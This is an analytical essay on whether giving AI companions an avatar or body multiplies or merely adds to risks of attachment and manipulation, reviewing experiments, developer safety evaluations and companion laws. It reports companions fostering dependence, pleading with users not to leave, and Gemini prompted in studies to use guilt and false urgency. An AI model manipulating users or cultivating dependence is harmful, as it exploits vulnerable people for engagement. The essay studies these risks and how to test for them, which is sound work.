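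Some of Chen and colleagues' interviewees expected otherwise. One said that a change in appearance might "reduce what I love about the AI before", and another linked a constant appearance to closeness. Others looked forward to a companion that visibly grew older with them. The reactions to the Replika and ChatGPT updates can't settle this disagreement, because neither update changed a companion's looks without also changing its replies. Replika's 2026 rebuild introduced more lifelike avatars but also added video calls, so reactions to it wouldn't isolate the effect of appearance either.

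The effect may also depend on how users explain a change in their companion. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum summary of MIT Media Lab research, says that many users distinguish the companion from the company or model that hosts it. They can then believe that the companion still exists but that the platform has trapped or censored it. A familiar face with unfamiliar replies might encourage this belief, because the companion would still appear to be there.

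### Who chooses a companion with a body

Comparing users of different products seems to be a quick way to estimate the effect of a body. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, who had all used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Replika users reported far more love for their chatbot, averaging 6.62 out of 10 compared with 2.44 for ChatGPT users. They also reported more emotional trust (5.72 versus 4.03), but the two groups' trust in their chatbot's performance was almost identical (4.54 versus 4.49).

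Replika has an avatar and ChatGPT doesn't, but their users also differed. Replika users were older on average and had lower incomes and less education. They reported more depression and were more inclined to attribute human qualities to technology and to believe AI might have a soul or spirit. About 27 percent of them thought some AI was already sentient, compared with 9 percent of ChatGPT users.

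Some of these differences could result from using Replika, but others, such as age, could not, which suggests that different kinds of people choose the two products. This self-selection can make a body seem to cause attachment even when it has no effect.

Attachment could be more common in apps with avatars even if avatars had no effect, because people who bond easily might be more likely to choose those apps. Suppose that 1,000 people bond easily with chatbots and 1,000 don't, and that half of the first group and a tenth of the second become attached to whichever companion they use. If 800 of the people who bond easily and 200 of the others choose an app with an avatar, 420 of its 1,000 users (400 + 20) become attached, or 42 percent. The remaining 1,000 people choose a text app, where 180 (100 + 80) become attached, or 18 percent.

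Surveys of current users also miss people who quit early. Someone who found Replika's avatar creepy would probably have deleted the app within a day, and so could not have joined a survey of people who had used it for a month. Recruiting from Reddit narrows the sample further, because people who discuss their companions online are likely to be unusually devoted. De Freitas told Boles that users who post there may have fewer friends offline, which could explain part of their reaction to updates.

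Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers have measured. Manoli and colleagues adjusted for demographic characteristics such as age and education, but this can't remove the effect of having sought out a companion. Replika also combines its avatar with other interface features, so comparing even identical groups of users wouldn't isolate the avatar's effect.

Self-selection could also hide a real effect. People with vivid imaginations may prefer text because they don't want a designer to decide what their companion looks like, and they may bond unusually strongly with a text companion. The text group would then seem more attached than average users, which would make a body's effect on attachment look smaller than it is. People like Vera never chose between a companion with a body and one without, because they became attached to an assistant they were using for something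 else.

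## Whether embodiment multiplies risk or adds to it

A risk multiplier scales up the harm done by another feature or behavior rather than adding a fixed amount, so calling embodiment a risk multiplier is a stronger claim than saying that it raises risk. Even if a good trial showed that people become more attached to a companion with a body than to the same companion without one, the body might make manipulative companions especially dangerous, or it might just make every companion a little more engaging.

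### Addition, potency and exposure

*T* is the effect a companion has on its users through text, and *B* is its effect once it has a body. *B* could be larger than *T* in at least three ways.

Addition: *B* = *T* + *a*

Potency: *B* = *k* × *T*

Exposure: *T* = *r* × *t*₀ and *B* = *r* × *t*₁

If embodiment works by addition, it adds the same amount *a* whatever the companion says. If it works by potency, it makes everything the companion says *k* times as effective. If it works by exposure, the effect per minute, *r*, stays the same, but people talk for *t*₁ minutes instead of *t*₀.

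An example with invented numbers shows how these possibilities differ. Two text companions each have users who chat for 20 minutes a day. The harmless one sometimes mentions a product, and its users spend an average of $2 a week on things they later regret. The manipulative one pushes its users to buy, and they spend an average of $10 a week on things they later regret. Giving each companion a body could add $3 to that weekly spending, make its words 1.5 times as effective, or lengthen the daily chat to 30 minutes.

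| What the body does | Harmless companion | Manipulative companion | Gap | Gap if everyone talks for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No body | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Adds $3 | $5 | $13 | $8 | $8 |
| Makes words 1.5 times as effective | $3 | $15 | $12 | $12 |
| Lengthens the chat to 30 minutes | $3 | $15 | $12 | $8 |

Potency and exposure produce the same total harm here, because 30 minutes is 1.5 times 20. So exposure also multiplies total harm, though not harm per minute. This assumes that every minute has the same effect. If most of the persuading happens in the first five minutes, longer chats matter less. Their effects differ only when everyone talks for the same time, so researchers can detect potency in a laboratory session of fixed length, but not exposure. A daily time limit would cancel the extra harm from exposure but not from potency.

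### Why a multiplier requires an interaction

If a body multiplies the effect of manipulation, the gap between manipulative and neutral behavior must be larger when the body is present. Statisticians call this difference between gaps an interaction:

Interaction = (manipulative with body − neutral with body) − (manipulative by text − neutral by text)

In the example, addition gives (13 − 5) − (10 − 2) = 0, and potency gives (15 − 3) − (10 − 2) = 4. Measuring this difference takes all four groups. A researcher who tested only the manipulative companion would find that the body raised regretted spending by $3 or $5, but could not tell from either figure alone whether the body multiplied the risk or added to it.

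Even a clear interaction wouldn't prove that the body had made the companion's *words* more effective, because some tactics need a body. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an experiment by Bailenson and Yee in which a virtual agent became more persuasive by copying people's movements without their noticing. A manipulative companion could do this only with a body, which would widen the gap between embodied and text companions even if every sentence had the same effect in both.

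### Why the answer depends on the scale

If the body adds $3 to regretted spending, spending rises from $2 to $5 with the harmless companion and from $10 to $13 with the manipulative one, which are increases of 150 percent and 30 percent. If the body instead makes words 1.5 times as effective, spending rises by 50 percent with both companions, which is $1 with the harmless one and $5 with the manipulative one. Researchers would therefore report an interaction only in the second case if they analyze dollars, and only in the first if they analyze percentages. If the body and the manipulation both have an effect, there will always be an interaction on at least one of these scales.

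In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the effects of two factors roughly added together, though neither factor was embodiment. Having a warm AI instead of a cold one led about one more person in 23 to come to like the AI less but miss it more. Talking about emotional matters instead of politics had the same effect. Together, the two affected one more person in 11, or 9.1 percentage points, close to the 8.7 that addition predicts.

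That looks like addition, but Kirk and colleagues also report odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Warmth multiplied the odds by 1.28, emotional topics by 1.27, and the two together by 1.70, close to the 1.63 that multiplication predicts. The same results fit addition on one scale and multiplication on the other. The number of additional people affected is usually the more useful scale for deciding whether companions should have bodies, and on that scale the two effects roughly added up.

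A scale with a maximum score could also hide a multiplier. When people returned to the sustainability experiment after two months, half of the whale's group already had the top score of 4 before talking to her again, so more persuasion couldn't have raised their scores. A group with a manipulative, embodied companion would be the first to reach the maximum.

### What the sustainability result can and can't show

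In that experiment, the unnamed woman's avatar raised low-packaging choices by 0.401 compared with no conversation, and the text chatbot raised them by 0.002. The ratio of these effects, about 200, is not a reliable measure of how much more persuasive the avatar was, because the chatbot's true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.276 to 0.279. The ratio would be 1.4 at the top of that range, enormous just above zero, and negative below zero.

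If the chatbot truly had no effect, there was nothing for the avatar to multiply, so it must have added an effect of its own. But the interval also includes a small positive effect for the chatbot, which a voice and face could have amplified.

The experiment also lacked one of the four groups needed to measure an interaction. It had a neutral chatbot, a neutral avatar, and three avatars with their own persuasive styles, but no chatbot with such a style. Thunberg's avatar beat the neutral one, an unnamed woman, by about 0.2 choices. If a text-only chatbot with Thunberg's style would have beaten the neutral chatbot by the same margin, the avatar only added to the effect of her style. A smaller margin would mean that the avatar amplified that effect. The 0.2 difference may also be due to chance, since the four avatars didn't differ significantly. None of the avatars was designed to manipulate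 people.

Time spent talking probably had little to do with the result. Conversations averaged 5.8 minutes and the minimum was five, so the avatars could have had little effect by keeping people talking longer. But that average covers all the agents, so conversation length may still have differed slightly between them.

### An estate agent who made small talk

In *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents*, Bickmore and Cassell tested something close to the multiplier idea. Fifty-eight people pretended to be looking for an apartment in Boston and talked to Rea, an animated estate agent developed at MIT. Rea either kept to business or also made small talk, which salespeople use to build trust. In half of the conditions, she appeared life-sized on a large screen. In the other half, people saw only the apartments and talked to her by telephone. A hidden operator ran her from a script,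 so what she said hardly varied apart from the small talk.

Bickmore and Cassell expected Rea's body to amplify the benefits of small talk, but it did roughly the opposite. People found her less tedious with small talk when they spoke by telephone, but less tedious without it when they could see her. How well they felt she understood them followed the same pattern. Overall, they liked her more and felt closer to her when they couldn't see her.

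Bickmore and Cassell suspect that their agent's body language seemed cold. She smiled only at particular moments and often looked away before speaking, which doesn't suit friendly chat. A body may therefore weaken a persuasive tactic if its movements don't match the words. Parmar and colleagues also expected an agent's animation, voice and drawing style to work best when they were consistent, rather than each adding a separate benefit.

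The experiment had about 15 people per group, so it could reliably detect only a very large interaction, of around 1.5 standard deviations or more. It also tested many outcomes, and several of the reported differences weren't quite statistically significant. The results are a reason not to assume that bodies amplify social tactics, but Rea's body was primitive, so they don't show what a modern avatar with well-matched expressions would do.

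*The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction* (2025) reports a more favorable result from comparing three versions of a virtual human: one with neutral dialogue, one with empathic dialogue, and one with both empathic dialogue and empathic visual expressions. People felt the most emotional empathy from the third version, but the difference between it and empathic dialogue alone was only marginally significant (*p* < .10). No version combined the visual expressions with neutral dialogue, so the experiment can't show whether the expressions strengthened the effect of the empathic dialogue or added a separate effect.

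### The argument that bodies make companions riskier

The argument that embodiment is dangerous has four premises: a body makes a companion feel more present; this presence makes people trust it, agree with it or become attached to it; these changes cause harm; and they last in everyday use. Even if all four are true, they establish only that embodiment raises risk. Showing that it multiplies risk would also require evidence of an interaction, in which a body adds more risk when other risk factors are present.

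The first premise has the most evidence behind it, but the effects are modest. In the meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues, adding a face raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, and less for behavior. Khan and Blagrove cite research in which a robot's physical body increased social presence when people could touch it, but had no effect or a negative one when they couldn't. People can't touch an avatar on a phone either. A face may do more for a fluent language model than it did for older characters, but a fluent model also creates more presence through text, which leaves less for the face to add.

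For the second premise, Lim and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Skalski and Tamborini in which the social presence of a virtual agent strengthened people's belief that blood pressure matters and their intention to have theirs tested. But researchers can't assign people to feel an agent's presence the way they can assign them to see a face. People who found an agent convincing may also say that it felt present, even if that feeling didn't persuade them.

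The effect also shrinks at each step. Suppose a body raises presence by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of presence raises persuasion by another 0.3 (an invented figure). The body then raises persuasion through presence by only 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.1 standard deviations, and a trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect that. The best reply is that bodies may persuade by some route other than presence. The unnamed woman changed people's choices without seeming any more credible than the chatbot, so she must have had some other advantage. This reply keeps the conclusion but gives up the premise that bodies persuade through presence. If it is right, presence questionnaires are a poor guide to risk.

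One objection to the third premise is that trust, persuasion and attachment aren't harmful in themselves. The sustainability avatars persuaded people to choose products with less packaging. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth increased attachment without detectably affecting emotional or social health. Someone worried about companions can reply that an average over ordinary adults may hide serious harm to a few, and that a company's aims may differ from its users'.

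Kirk and colleagues did find one small drawback. People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same, which suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being harmed. If the main harm is that companions take up time people could spend better, the amount of time people spend with a companion matters more than how strongly each conversation affects them, and a body could do harm just by making the companion pleasant to spend time with.

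The fourth premise is the weakest. Novelty wears off, and after two months the unnamed woman's effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One conversation doesn't need to have a lasting effect if the user comes back every evening, but then the avatar has to keep influencing the user every evening. A user may stop noticing it after a week or switch to text, and no trial has followed people for long enough to find out.

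### Who might be affected more

A group can be more vulnerable to AI companions in general without being especially sensitive to embodiment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 percent of lonely users and 2 percent of other users become dependent on a text companion. If adding a body multiplies both risks by 1.5, they rise to 15 and 3 percent, which is five more cases per hundred lonely users and one more per hundred others. If it adds two percentage points to both, they rise to 12 and 4 percent. In both cases, lonely users start from a higher risk but don't respond to the body in any special way.

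Most of the evidence about vulnerable users concerns this starting risk. Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) describes a study of Character.AI in which users with few friends offline felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) argues that the risk seems to concentrate in heavy users, who are often isolated. Neither finding comes from comparing companions with and without bodies.

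In *How do Lonely, Young Adults Perceive Interactive Technologies With Varying Human-Likeness?*, Horstmann and Boußard tested whether loneliness changes the effect of a body. They had 101 adults aged 18 to 35 talk for about ten minutes to either Alexa or the small robot Nao, partly about happy and sad experiences. They expected a human-like form to appeal less to people with long-lasting loneliness, because earlier research had found that such people often react badly to social technology. They found no significant sign that loneliness changed how much the robot's form improved ratings of its sociability (*p* = .408), its competence (*p* = .607) or the conversation overall (*p* = .645).

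With 87 people in those analyses, the study could reliably detect an interaction only if it explained about 9 percent of the variation in ratings, and the estimated interactions explained around 1 percent. Participants were mostly students and not very lonely, and Nao is a physical robot. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that lonely people are especially susceptible to embodiment, but no comparable evidence supports that idea.

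Depression is a different vulnerability. *Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App*, the two-week trial, reports that animating the coach improved students' ratings of the app whether or not they had depressive symptoms.

The concern about children rests on what companions say and who can use them. Stanford University (2025) describes a risk assessment in which testers easily drew inappropriate dialogue about sex, self-harm and drugs from chatbots. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that the Grok app was reportedly rated for ages 12 and up when xAI released a sexually explicit character in it, and that Curio sells talking stuffed animals for children as young as three. These are good reasons to protect children from such products, whether or not they have a face. A three-year-old may well be more likely than an adult to believe that a talking bear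 is alive, but that is an assumption until someone compares the bear with a plain speaker that uses the same voice.

No experiment appears to have tested whether giving an AI companion a body has a stronger effect on people with an anxious attachment style, who worry a lot about losing people close to them. They might find it hard to give up a face that always looks pleased to see them, or they may already bond so strongly with a text companion that a face adds little.

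A body might affect different people in opposite directions. Extroverts were willing to pay more for an apartment when they could see Rea, while introverts were willing to pay more when they talked to her by telephone, though this difference wasn't quite significant (*p* < .08). If this pattern is real, an average effect near zero could hide a higher risk for some users and a lower risk for others.

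### The same mechanism in a health coach

If a body multiplies the effect of whatever a companion says, it also multiplies the effect of good advice. For example, if a text coach gets people to walk ten extra minutes a day and a body makes its advice 1.5 times as effective, they will walk fifteen extra minutes. Removing bodies from all companions would then sacrifice some of these benefits. If a body instead adds a fixed amount of dependence, giving one to a well-meaning coach does as much extra harm as giving one to a manipulative companion.

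*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) summarizes a Stanford report that takes a similar view of companions in general. According to the report, the features that reduce loneliness or let people practice social skills can also produce dependency and isolation, and the net effect is an open question.

The evidence that visual embodiment helps users is about as weak as the evidence that it harms them. Anyone who doubts that an animated coach improves health, because the trials are small and change several interface features at once, should be equally doubtful that an animated companion creates dependence.

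## How safety evaluations could test the effect of a body

AI developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the model and the safety tests they ran on it. Some of these tests concern manipulation or emotional reliance, but they give regulators little evidence about embodied companions because they cover only text and sometimes voice. None of the tests described below included a visible character.

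### What developers test now

OpenAI added a test of emotional reliance in October 2025, in a supplement to its GPT-5 system card. Language models check whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules about unhealthy dependence or attachment. After an update, the share of replies that followed the rules rose from 50 to 97 percent, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. This does not show that users became less dependent.

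OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a version of the test for users under 18. OpenAI trained Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra scored higher than the previous model on difficult examples taken from real use.

OpenAI built separate tests for its newest voice models. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes one based on recordings that users had agreed to share. OpenAI transcribed the recordings, had the model respond, and graded the responses. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and the older voice model scored 0.88, a difference that wasn't significant. For a second test, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts and converted them to speech, and it reported an improvement from 0.72 to 0.91. The new model may have done less well on the recordings because they often came from longer conversations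 in which users kept pushing. Both tests graded only the model's replies and didn't measure how listeners felt.

Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 5 on user wellbeing, among other areas, and reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

xAI's tests matter especially because the company launched Ani. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the test of manipulation is a word game between two AI models. Grok has 15 turns to get a weaker model to say a secret word without saying it first, and loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of games, and xAI concluded that it posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. That is a lot to conclude from a word game. Getting a program to say "umbrella" takes different skills from getting a person to sign a petition, which language models already do well.

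The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes self-harm, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not manipulation, emotional reliance or companions. Common Sense Media's assessment is the closest anyone has come to testing xAI's animated characters. Its testers used them in the app to look for hazards, so they didn't compare the characters with a faceless version.

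Other researchers test whether models are willing to manipulate. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. A model that agrees to try may still be unconvincing.

### Google's tests with people

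Google's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured how people respond in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants either chatted by text with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read a set of cards with arguments for one side. The topics were public policy, investments and dietary supplements.

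The researchers recorded changes in belief and also asked people to act. For example, participants could give up part of a £3 bonus to support a campaign group, which the researchers later explained was fictitious. Gemini had the same hidden goal in two versions of the chat, but only one included instructions to use manipulative tactics such as guilt and false urgency.

In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it didn't. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or agreed to sign a petition. Both did better than the cards. Instructions to manipulate did increase some changes of belief about investments and supplements.

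Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion. This doesn't prove that they backfire, since Gemini may have used guilt on people who were already resisting. But it shows that counting manipulative sentences poorly predicts how even a text-only conversation will affect someone.

Akbulut and colleagues name audio, video and companionship as subjects for future research. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says Google will next study "audio, video, and image inputs". Inputs are what the user sends to the model, so such a study could show whether seeing the user's face helps an AI manipulate them, without testing the effect of giving the AI a face.

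Google's formal risk threshold might also fail to cover the effects of a body. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for models that can change beliefs and behavior enough to cause severe, large-scale harm. A companion that persuades lonely people to overspend would probably fall below it. The framework also assesses models, and a company can add an avatar to a model that has already passed.

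The table summarizes the main tests.

| Test | Channel | What it measures | Measures people's reactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, emotional reliance | Text and voice | Whether replies break company rules | No |
| xAI, word game | Text | Whether another model says the word | No |
| Kowal and colleagues | Text | Whether the model agrees to persuade | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Text | Manipulative tactics, beliefs and choices | Yes |

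### What a test of replies can detect

*INTIMA*, the best-known benchmark for companionship, also grades replies. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional relationships with AI to identify behaviors such as naming the AI or preferring it to people. They then had three language models write 368 prompts covering 31 such behaviors. An automatic grader labels each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neither.

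In all four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested, replies that reinforced companionship were much more common than replies that maintained boundaries. In one prompt, the user tells the AI that it is the only one who truly understands them. Google's Gemma replied that this "means *so* much to me". Claude was also warm but encouraged the user to nurture human relationships.

The grading seems fairly consistent. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) had three AI judges rate each behavior as low, medium or high, and all three gave different ratings in only about 1.6 percent of cases, compared with the 22 percent expected from random ratings. But consistent judges can still be wrong about how a reply would affect a person.

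Such a benchmark is useful when a new avatar comes with a new persona. If Ani's instructions make her possessive, her replies to the prompts should show it, and her designers could fix it by changing the instructions.

But if a company adds a face without changing the model or its instructions, the same prompts will produce the same kinds of replies, so the benchmark score won't change even if users become twice as attached. Fixed prompts also miss any indirect effect of the face, because if users confide in it more, they will send messages that the benchmark may not contain. Grading real conversations from people randomly assigned to the two versions would detect that change, but it wouldn't show how people feel when a companion with a face says it will miss them.

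### A trial with four versions

An adequate test would need four versions of one companion: with and without a body, each with either neutral or relationship-seeking behavior. All four are necessary because testing whether a body amplifies the effect of relationship-seeking behavior requires measuring that effect both with and without a body.

The researchers would first make every version of the companion identical except for its body, with the same model, voice, memory and reply speed. Deskmate could add the face, but the provider might update the underlying service halfway through a long trial. Researchers could avoid this by hosting a model themselves, but it would be less like the products people use. They would also have to decide what the voice-only groups see. A blank screen would match a voice call, while a moving pattern would control for having something to look at.

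Next they would create the two kinds of behavior. The relationship-seeking companion could behave like the warm versions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, while the neutral one would be equally helpful but more reserved. Before starting their own trial, they would run INTIMA's prompts through both companions to check that the replies differ as intended.

Participants would then use their companion as much as they liked for at least four weeks, so researchers could measure whether a face makes them talk longer. They would also have one fixed-length conversation in the first week, before habits diverge, and another in the last week, to test whether a face makes each minute more persuasive. In these conversations, the companion could recommend how to spend a small bonus, sometimes giving good advice and sometimes bad.

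The researchers would choose one main outcome in advance. For attachment, a good candidate is how much money someone would accept to give up the companion for a week. The researchers would carry out the deal with some randomly chosen participants, which discourages exaggeration because someone who asks for too much may miss a deal they would have liked. Secondary outcomes could include time spent with the companion, following bad advice and contact with friends, along with questionnaires on social presence, trust and dependence.

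Evaluators have to keep measuring after access ends, because they can see how hard a companion is to leave only when people leave it. One week and two months later, they could ask participants about distress and loneliness, and whether they have found a replacement. Someone who downloads another companion the same evening may be more attached to companionship in general than to that particular character.

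### Ethical limits and stopping rules

A trial of emotional dependence can succeed only if some participants risk becoming dependent. Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers can't justify causing real harm in an experiment, so they used invented funds and supplements with small sums of money. That works for bad investment advice, but an attachment formed during a trial would be real, and researchers couldn't undo it by explaining the experiment afterwards.

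Researchers should therefore tell participants at the start that the companion may try to build a relationship with them, and give the date they will lose access to it. This warning may make participants more guarded than ordinary users. The researchers would probably also exclude children and people in a mental health crisis to protect them, so the trial would provide no evidence about two groups that regulators worry about most.

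The trial needs stopping rules at two levels. For an individual, talk of self-harm or a sharp rise in distress would trigger a call from a clinician and, if necessary, a gradual end to access. For the whole trial, an independent board would compare serious harms between the groups at set times. Because repeated looks at the data make false alarms more likely, boards often require much stronger evidence early on, such as a *p*-value below .001. This trial could sensibly require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare success.

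### How many people it would take

Measure the outcome in standard deviations, and put *n* people in each of the four groups. The average of one group then has a sampling variance of 1/*n*. A difference of differences combines four averages, so its variance is 4/*n* and its standard error is 2/√*n*. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent threshold, the true effect *d* must be 2.8 standard errors, as in the earlier calculations:

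*d* = 2.8 × 2/√*n*, so *n* = (5.6/*d*)²

If the body's effect is 0.2 standard deviations larger with the relationship-seeking companion than with the neutral one, *n* is about 785 per group, or 3,140 people across the four groups. Detecting a simple difference of 0.2 between two groups takes only about 785 people in total. By comparing everyone whose companion had a body with everyone whose companion didn't, the larger trial would also detect an average effect as small as 0.1.

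An interaction of 0.2 is also fairly optimistic. Suppose relationship-seeking behavior increases attachment by 0.2 when the companion has no body, and a body makes that behavior 1.5 times as effective. The increase with a body is then 0.3, so the interaction is only 0.1, and the trial would need more than 3,100 people in each group.

The next table shows the smallest interaction that some existing studies could have reliably detected if they had split all their participants equally among four such groups.

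| Study | Participants | Smallest interaction (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agent who made small talk | 58 | 1.47 |
| *Future You* | 92 | 1.17 |
| Sustainability experiment | 576 | 0.47 |
| MIT and OpenAI trial | 981 | 0.36 |
| Month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 0.25 |
| Google's nine manipulation studies | 10,101 | 0.11 |

Google's studies show that a company can recruit enough people, but each participant had only one short conversation. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a better guide to what is feasible over a month, though it had about two-thirds of the participants needed.

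Measuring the outcome before the trial as well as after could close that gap. If the two scores correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first removes 36 percent of the variance, and about 500 people per group are enough. But only half of the participants in the sustainability experiment returned after two months, and at that rate researchers would have to recruit twice as many people. Recruiting more people wouldn't remove the bias if the face itself affected who dropped out, so it is worth paying participants to answer the final survey even if they abandoned the companion in the first week.

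### Cheaper partial tests

A company could estimate an avatar's effect on use by releasing it in stages. Suppose it launches the avatar in Canada in March and in Australia in June. Between February and April, average daily use rises from 20 to 26 minutes in Canada and from 20 to 24 in Australia. Subtracting the Australian increase from the Canadian one gives an estimated effect of two minutes a day. This assumes that use in Canada would have risen by four minutes without the avatar, as it did in Australia, which is doubtful when one country is heading into spring and the other into autumn.

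Choosing users at random for early access removes that problem but leaves others. The release may bundle the avatar with new features, as Replika's rebuild did with video calls. Existing users may also react to the change itself, as many did after the Replika and GPT-5 updates, so a fall in use after an avatar arrives could mean that they dislike the face or just that they miss what they had before. People who download an update also haven't agreed to join a study of emotional dependence.

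Some apps let users turn the avatar on and off, but comparing the same person's days with and without it can mislead because users choose when to see it. If someone turns the avatar on when they feel lonely, it will seem to have made them lonelier.

Randomizing the *default* is better. The app would open with the avatar on for half of its users and off for the rest, and anyone could change the setting. Suppose 80 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second use the avatar, and the first group talks two minutes longer a day on average. The default changed what half of the users did (80 − 30 = 50 percent), so the estimated effect on those users is 2/0.5, or four minutes a day. This works only if the default affects talking time solely through the avatar. It also doesn't measure the effect on people who would use the avatar whatever the default, who may be the most attached to it.

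Usage logs are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread, because counts of minutes and messages don't show whether a user has a habit or an attachment. Searching the conversations for signs of attachment helps somewhat. According to Windows Central, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show heightened emotional attachment. That estimate depends on what people type, so it leaves out users who never mention being attached.

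Estimates of emotional engagement can vary widely by source. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) describes an analysis of 137,154 posts, in which at least 30.5 percent of complaints about GPT-5 involved emotional engagement. The researchers contrast this with OpenAI's estimate of 1.9 percent and argue that frequency of use understates the scale of the effect. But people who complain about losing a model are likely to be unusually attached to it, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The posts may be more useful as an early warning, since signs of emotional dependence began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o launched, months before the public discussion.

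Logs are much more informative when the company has randomized something, such as the default setting, because it can then compare groups instead of guessing at users' motives. Outside researchers can rarely randomize a product's settings themselves. The Stanford report that Linthicum summarizes calls for partnerships in which companies provide data from real use and academics provide independence. For avatars, the most valuable data would be the results of any randomized tests companies have already run to see whether a face keeps customers talking.

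## Whether law and company policy should treat embodied companions differently

Legislators have started to regulate AI companions without waiting for an experiment comparing the same companion with and without a body. Most of their laws don't mention bodies and apply to software that keeps up an emotional relationship with its user, whether through a chat window or an animated character.

### What brings a companion under the law

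China has some of the most detailed rules. Its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. The definition covers text, images, audio and video, according to the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and none of the 32 articles adds a duty for companions with a visible body.

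Under these rules, companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer children under 14 any other service of this kind. They may not indulge users in ways that create dependence and damage their real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the company must stop the service and may not use further conversation to keep them. A companion that responds with a plea like Nomi's "please don't go" could break this last rule whether or not it has a face.

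China's fines for serious violations start at 10,000 yuan and reach 200,000 (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A large company would probably worry more about regulators' power to shut down the service. The law firm thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

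The Chinese government has aims besides protecting users' mental health. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites reports that one of the government's main motives is concern about the falling birth rate, since people in love with chatbots may not look for human partners. That concern gives it no reason to treat a text-only romance more leniently than one with an avatar.

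California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and sustaining a relationship. The law's text (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025) doesn't define those features, which would presumably include a face but might also include a first name or a claim to have missed the user.

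Only one of SB 243's duties directly concerns appearance. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" or telling the minor to engage in such conduct. The law uses a federal statute's definition of that conduct, which covers sexual acts and the lewd display of genitals, so showing a minor a flirtatious character in lingerie might not violate this duty.

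A companion's appearance can also affect whether users must be told it is artificial. For adults, SB 243 requires this notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. An anime character is less likely to be mistaken for a human than a fluent text chatbot or a photorealistic face, so giving a companion a body could either create the duty to notify or remove it. Known minors must always get the notice, with a reminder at least every three hours.

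According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's law came earlier in 2025 than California's and has similar transparency and safety rules, but California was the first state to add protections specifically for young people. New York defines an AI companion by whether the system remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

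The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A face alone isn't such a technique, although the act's preamble mentions that virtual reality could make manipulation easier. The ban would be hard to enforce against an ordinary avatar, because the authorities would have to show both the distortion and the harm. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, reports that some members of the European Parliament want the act to list AI companions as high-risk.

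The table shows what each law covers and where a companion's appearance matters.

| Law | What it covers | Where appearance matters |
|---|---|---|
| China, human-like interaction | Continuing emotional interaction | No special role |
| China, digital humans (draft) | Simulated human appearance | Decides whether the law applies |
| California, SB 243 | Ongoing relationships that meet social needs | Explicit images for minors; whether adults need a notice |
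| New York | Memory, emotional questions and personal dialogue | No special role |
| EU, ban on manipulation | Techniques that distort behavior and risk significant harm | Only as part of such a technique |

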